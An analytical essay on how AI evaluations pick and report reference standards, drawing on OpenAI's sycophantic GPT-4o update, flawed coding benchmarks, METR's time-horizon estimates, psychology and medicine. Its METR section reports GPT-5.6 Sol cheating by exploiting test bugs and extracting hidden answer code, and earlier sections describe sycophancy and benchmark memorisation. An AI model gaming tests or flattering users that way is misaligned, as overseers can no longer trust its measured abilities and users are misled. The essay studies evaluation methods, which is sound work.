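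OpenAI judged the update a failure by other standards. Its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A few test users had favored the model, but negative feedback from the much larger public after the release was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it decided to withdraw the update. A reference that consists of people's ratings therefore has to specify who gave them and when.

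OpenAI could have avoided this mistake without knowing a true objective. It already had a written rule against sycophancy and testers who sensed that something was wrong. But it lacked an evaluation that applied the rule and a settled procedure for when testers' judgments conflicted with metrics. In response, the company said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and block releases when qualitative evidence indicates behavioral problems, even if A/B tests look good.

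It is easy to overrate the testers in hindsight, because OpenAI does not report how often they voice similar doubts about updates that turn out well. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers have doubts about 80 percent of the bad ones. If they also have doubts about 60 percent of the good ones, a doubt raises the probability that an update is bad only from 10 to 13 percent. If they have doubts about just 10 percent of the good ones, it raises the probability to 47 percent. A company can find out how well its testers' doubts predict bad updates by recording those doubts and how each update turned out.

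### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming skill, has a reference that looks more objective than users' ratings, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers screen problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. Each problem comes from a real issue reported in an open-source project. The model receives the issue's description and the existing code, and writes a change. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests from the project's own fix.

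OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the problem description did not mention. In 18.8 percent, they checked for functionality that the description did not ask for. Another 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

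The engineers looked only at problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4 percent they found flawed is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Those 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 percent of the 500, and the other 362 may include more. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6 percent, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9 percent.

The engineers found the tests flawed by comparing them with the problem descriptions, which set the standard that the tests misapply. They did not need a true measure of programming skill. In one problem, the description asks for a change that lets a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. A program that reads the hints correctly but gives the function another name will fail. In a second problem, the original developers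 had fixed three faults together, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one.

OpenAI's other complaint needs a different standard. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fixes or exact details of the descriptions, which they had evidently seen in training. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly call for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

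A model that remembers a solution passes the tests, and its program may do everything the description asks. Its score misleads only someone who uses it to judge how well the model would handle unseen problems. OpenAI could not object to the score without saying what it was supposed to indicate.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and two groups then reviewed them. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the 731. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. The engineers were also more than twice as likely to identify tests that let incomplete work pass as a task's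 main fault.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without having to decide which group was right, because either count was high enough to justify doing so. But both groups reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither could correct what the filter had missed among the other 445.

### One model, three time horizons

A flawed test can fail a model that did the work, but a model can also pass without doing it. The second problem spoiled a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a nonprofit that estimates AI models' "time horizons". A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup.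 On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR could have published only the result of its standard method, but it said that none of these numbers was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The first number concerns tasks that Sol completes within the rules, as far as METR could detect violations, and the last counts any passing result, however Sol got it. But METR wanted to know what Sol is able to do, and an attempt at cheating does not show whether Sol could have done the task honestly. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several informative long tasks.

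For its conclusions about safety, METR relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. Both sources have weaknesses, since OpenAI supplied the scores for its own model and the trend is a poor guide to whether a particular model has departed from it, which is one of the things a safety evaluation should detect.

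Another approach is to measure cheating separately, as the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, does with its benchmark CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives the benchmark's estimates of how likely models are to cheat, including 11 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 78 percent for Grok. A separate figure lets readers decide how much cheating matters. But METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate is also relative to a particular setup.

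Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article from MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

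The reference for the first of these tasks is the opinion of METR's staff, and there is no hidden answer for a model to find. That opinion has some authority even if no one claims it is correct, because the staff would use the evaluations.

### Imperfect standards in psychology and medicine

Psychologists once validated tests mainly by comparing the scores with a criterion, an independent measure of whatever they wanted to predict. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle cares only about how they will do the job, so a correlation between puzzle scores and later performance is all she needs. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, point out that this kind of validation involves accepting the criterion as an adequate definition of what the test is supposed to measure, and someone who accepts a named reference does the same.

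Often no adequate criterion exists. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, psychologists want to know whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and they use a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist rates an otherwise easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity. Calling the rating "the criterion" does not make it more accurate than the test, and checking it against a better criterion raises the same question about the better one's accuracy. Cronbach and Meehl borrow the phrase "infinite frustration" for this regress.

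They propose construct validity for such cases. A construct is an attribute that psychologists postulate, such as proneness to anxiety, and no single measurement defines it. Suppose test scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn they have failed an exam. Someone who reports only that correlation has not interpreted it, and so has no interpretation to defend.

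Once an investigator says that the test measures anxiety, however, a critic can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead. The investigator then has to check other predictions, for instance that high scorers seem tense to people who know them and that the scores have little to do with students' career aims. The evidence is how well the whole pattern of results fits the theory, and no single measure is the standard.

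Researchers who lack a perfect measure of a construct can also use imperfect ones to set limits on how much of a test reflects it. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 percent (0.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, Cronbach and Meehl take 36 percent (0.60 squared) as a tentative lower limit for the relevant share, which would then lie between 36 and 84 percent.

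People can even end up trusting a test more than its original criterion. They first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. The readings then turned out to be more consistent than touch and to reveal regularities, such as the stable melting points of materials, so touch stopped being the standard. Cronbach and Meehl say that Binet's intelligence test replaced teachers' opinions of their pupils in a similar way.

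"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" argues that investigators at best adopt a construct and never demonstrate that it is correct. A user who rejects the theory behind a test must also reject its validation and validate the test herself. Similarly, naming a reference evaluator leaves each reader to decide whether to endorse it, but a theory gives her more to examine than an evaluator's name does.

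Construct validation can help a developer find out what AI judges are responding to, but it cannot settle whether she should want more of it. This limits the method when the construct is something like the quality of an answer. Psychologists keep a construct such as anxiety because it helps them predict behavior. If the scores of ten AI judges rise and fall together, they probably reflect a common cause, but that cause may be a shared bias toward long answers.

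Diagnostic medicine uses a single declared standard and has rules for reporting it. STARD 2015 is a 30-item checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare an "index test" with a "reference standard", the best available way of establishing whether a patient has the condition. The term "gold standard" is reserved for a reference standard without errors. Researchers who follow the checklist describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, and justify their choice if there were alternatives. They also report whether the people who read each test knew the result of the other, how they handled unclear results, and whether they set the threshold for a positive result in advance.

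Good reporting does not remove the errors of a reference standard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the reference standard correctly classifies 90 percent of the sick patients and 90 percent of the healthy ones. It will give positive results for 90 patients who have the disease and 90 who do not. A perfect new test will detect all 100 sick patients but agree with only 90 of the reference standard's 180 positive results, so its measured sensitivity will be 50 percent. That figure accurately describes agreement with the reference standard, but a physician who took it as the new test's chance of detecting the disease would wrongly reject the test.

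Medical researchers also watch for incorporation bias, which arises when the test being evaluated is part of the reference standard, so the test is partly compared with itself. OpenAI created the same problem for GPT-4o by using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both in training and in the A/B test.

### When to stop training and which method to use

A developer deciding when to stop training usually needs only one named reference, if she endorses it and keeps it out of the reward. She saves copies of the model during training, scores each with the reference and uses the best. Mistakes are easy to undo because she can switch to another saved copy if she later changes her mind.

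She should not report the winning score as it stands, though. If twenty copies are equally good and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. She can correct this by using the same reference to score the chosen copy again on new prompts. A signal that is easier to obtain, such as the self-internalization gap, can let her consult the reference less often, but she still needs the reference to check the signal.

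This procedure fails when the reference shares a weakness with the proxy. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold score kept rising as the model learned to earn high scores without doing the task, so a developer who waited for that score to peak would have kept training. She needs a second reference to catch this, and reading a sample of outputs at each stage may be enough.

Comparisons between methods can stay accurate despite errors that make absolute figures unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between individual people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An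 error that multiplies every horizon by the same number cancels when one horizon is divided by another.

However, the error has to affect both sides of a comparison equally. Cheating affected Sol more than other models, so even Sol's rank depends on how METR scores the cheating. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating attempts as successes makes Sol's horizon more than twenty times as long.

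The scale can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed the performance of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Two training methods that each multiply a model's horizon by ten may therefore improve the model by very different amounts.

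A named reference is enough to show that one method beats another on that reference. To choose a method for other purposes, a developer also needs a second reference whose errors are unlikely to favor the same method. She may not have to decide which reference is right. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, training with the strong judge gave better results than training with the weak one whichever reference they used.

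### Reporting a result

A named reference is enough to report a divergence, as long as practitioners claim nothing more. They do claim more when they use words such as "capability" and "quality", because most readers will take these words to apply beyond the tasks or judges in the study.

Figures on how long AI systems can work alone are an example. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents succeed at the company's own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. Since the agents still failed at more than half of these tasks, their 50 percent time horizon on this work is presumably less than four hours, well below the lowest of METR's three estimates for Sol. The comparison is rough, since the agents and the scoring may differ.

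Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind to argue that charts like METR's are badly misleading about what AI can do. He blames automatic scoring, which favors clear-cut tasks over the messier ones people face at work. His title is stronger than his argument requires, because both sets of figures can be correct for their own tasks. Even within OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs and 25 percent of tasks writing one kind of code.

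But Naam has a good objection to using METR's figures alone to predict when AI will automate a company's research. That prediction needs evidence that success on the benchmark correlates with success at the company. A second reference, made up of tasks from the company's own work, can provide that evidence, and neither set of tasks has to be the true measure of ability.

### Replacing an evaluator

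To replace an evaluator for a good reason, people need a standard other than the evaluator's own verdicts and a procedure for deciding what to do about the faults they find. For SWE-bench Verified, the standard was the problem descriptions, and the procedure was independent review by several engineers, followed by another team checking each flaw they reported.

Such a procedure has to check for errors in both directions. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that a model tended to fail, so deleting the flawed ones would have raised scores automatically. The score of a model that got 80.9 percent and failed all 82 flawed problems would have risen to nearly 97 percent. Problems with overly lenient tests would mostly have stayed in, because models pass them. OpenAI avoided skewing the scores this way by dropping the benchmark, and it checked for lenient tests when it audited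 SWE-Bench Pro.

Old results need rescoring as well. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the tasks behind its time horizons. It increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and changed or removed others, generally because they had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models so that readers could compare them on the same tasks.

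The history of the thermometer suggests that developers might justify a new judge by showing that it roughly agrees with the old one on ordinary outputs and does better in cases where people already know the answer. For example, a developer could insert a false claim into each of a hundred good answers and count how often each judge lowers the score. This requires only agreement that the altered answers are worse, not a complete true objective.

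She could not use the same experiment to decide how heavily to penalize length, because sensible people disagree about that. For such choices, the procedure has to specify who decides, whom they must consult and when they will revisit the question.

### Releasing a system to people who did not choose the reference

A developer who trains a model for her own use can rely on her own endorsement of a reference, but the public has not endorsed that reference. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could capture every preference. Even if most users like a model, their approval gives other users little reason to accept it.

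A developer can recognize that a chatbot has harmed someone without having a true objective, meaning a function that ranks all possible outputs correctly. Suppose a chatbot encourages a distressed man to act on a dangerous impulse. This harms him even if he gave the answer a thumbs-up and every judge approved, and telling him afterward that the model had failed relative to some other reference would not address the harm. To recognize it, the developer needs to know what happened to him and to judge that it was bad, a judgment he and almost everyone else would share. On matters without such agreement, such as how warm a chatbot should be, believing that a true objective exists would not tell her which setting to choose.

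The public lacks a way to contest the developer's choice. A published standard such as the Model Spec helps because users can point to it when a model violates it. Being able to reverse a release also helps. OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, but a company that releases a model for download cannot recall the copies. The harder a release is to undo, the more checking the developer should do beforehand with people whose interests and judgments differ from her own.

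Those people also need the freedom to publish what they find. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of their review, but it also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A reader told only that METR was the evaluator would not know that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of its conclusions.

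### What a report of divergence should state

Standards for reporting AI evaluations have begun to appear, including two that METR (2025) says its staff contributed to. STREAM covers the information companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and so far concentrates on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Anyone who reports that optimizing a proxy has lowered the reference score, or widened the gap between the proxy and reference scores, should state at least the following.

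| Item | What to state | What readers could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The judge or people, their instructions and settings, the date, and whether the researchers chose the reference before seeing results | What disagrees with the proxy, and whether it was picked to disagree |
| Baseline | The starting policy and its score on both the proxy and the reference | Whether the reference score fell below its starting level or only from a peak |
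| Policy set | Which policies the researchers compared, how they produced them and how far these had moved from the baseline | Whether a failure happened in training or is merely possible |
| Scale | The units, the random error, and the treatment of unclear results and cheating | Whether the size of a gap means anything |
| Independent checks | Results from other references, including unfavorable ones, and any data, developer or instructions they share with the proxy or the first reference | Whether the finding is likely to hold for anyone who does not endorse the reference |

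Such a report can be short. For Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, it would name the proxy, the panel and the untrained model, specify that all the policies came from one training run, and give the panel's scores as shares of the rubric's weight. Those scores peaked partway through training. In the independent checks, the final model scored above its baseline on HealthBench but below it when GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric. Readers who trust the rubrics will conclude that training helped but went on somewhat too long, while those who trust GPT-5.4's overall ratings will prefer the original model.
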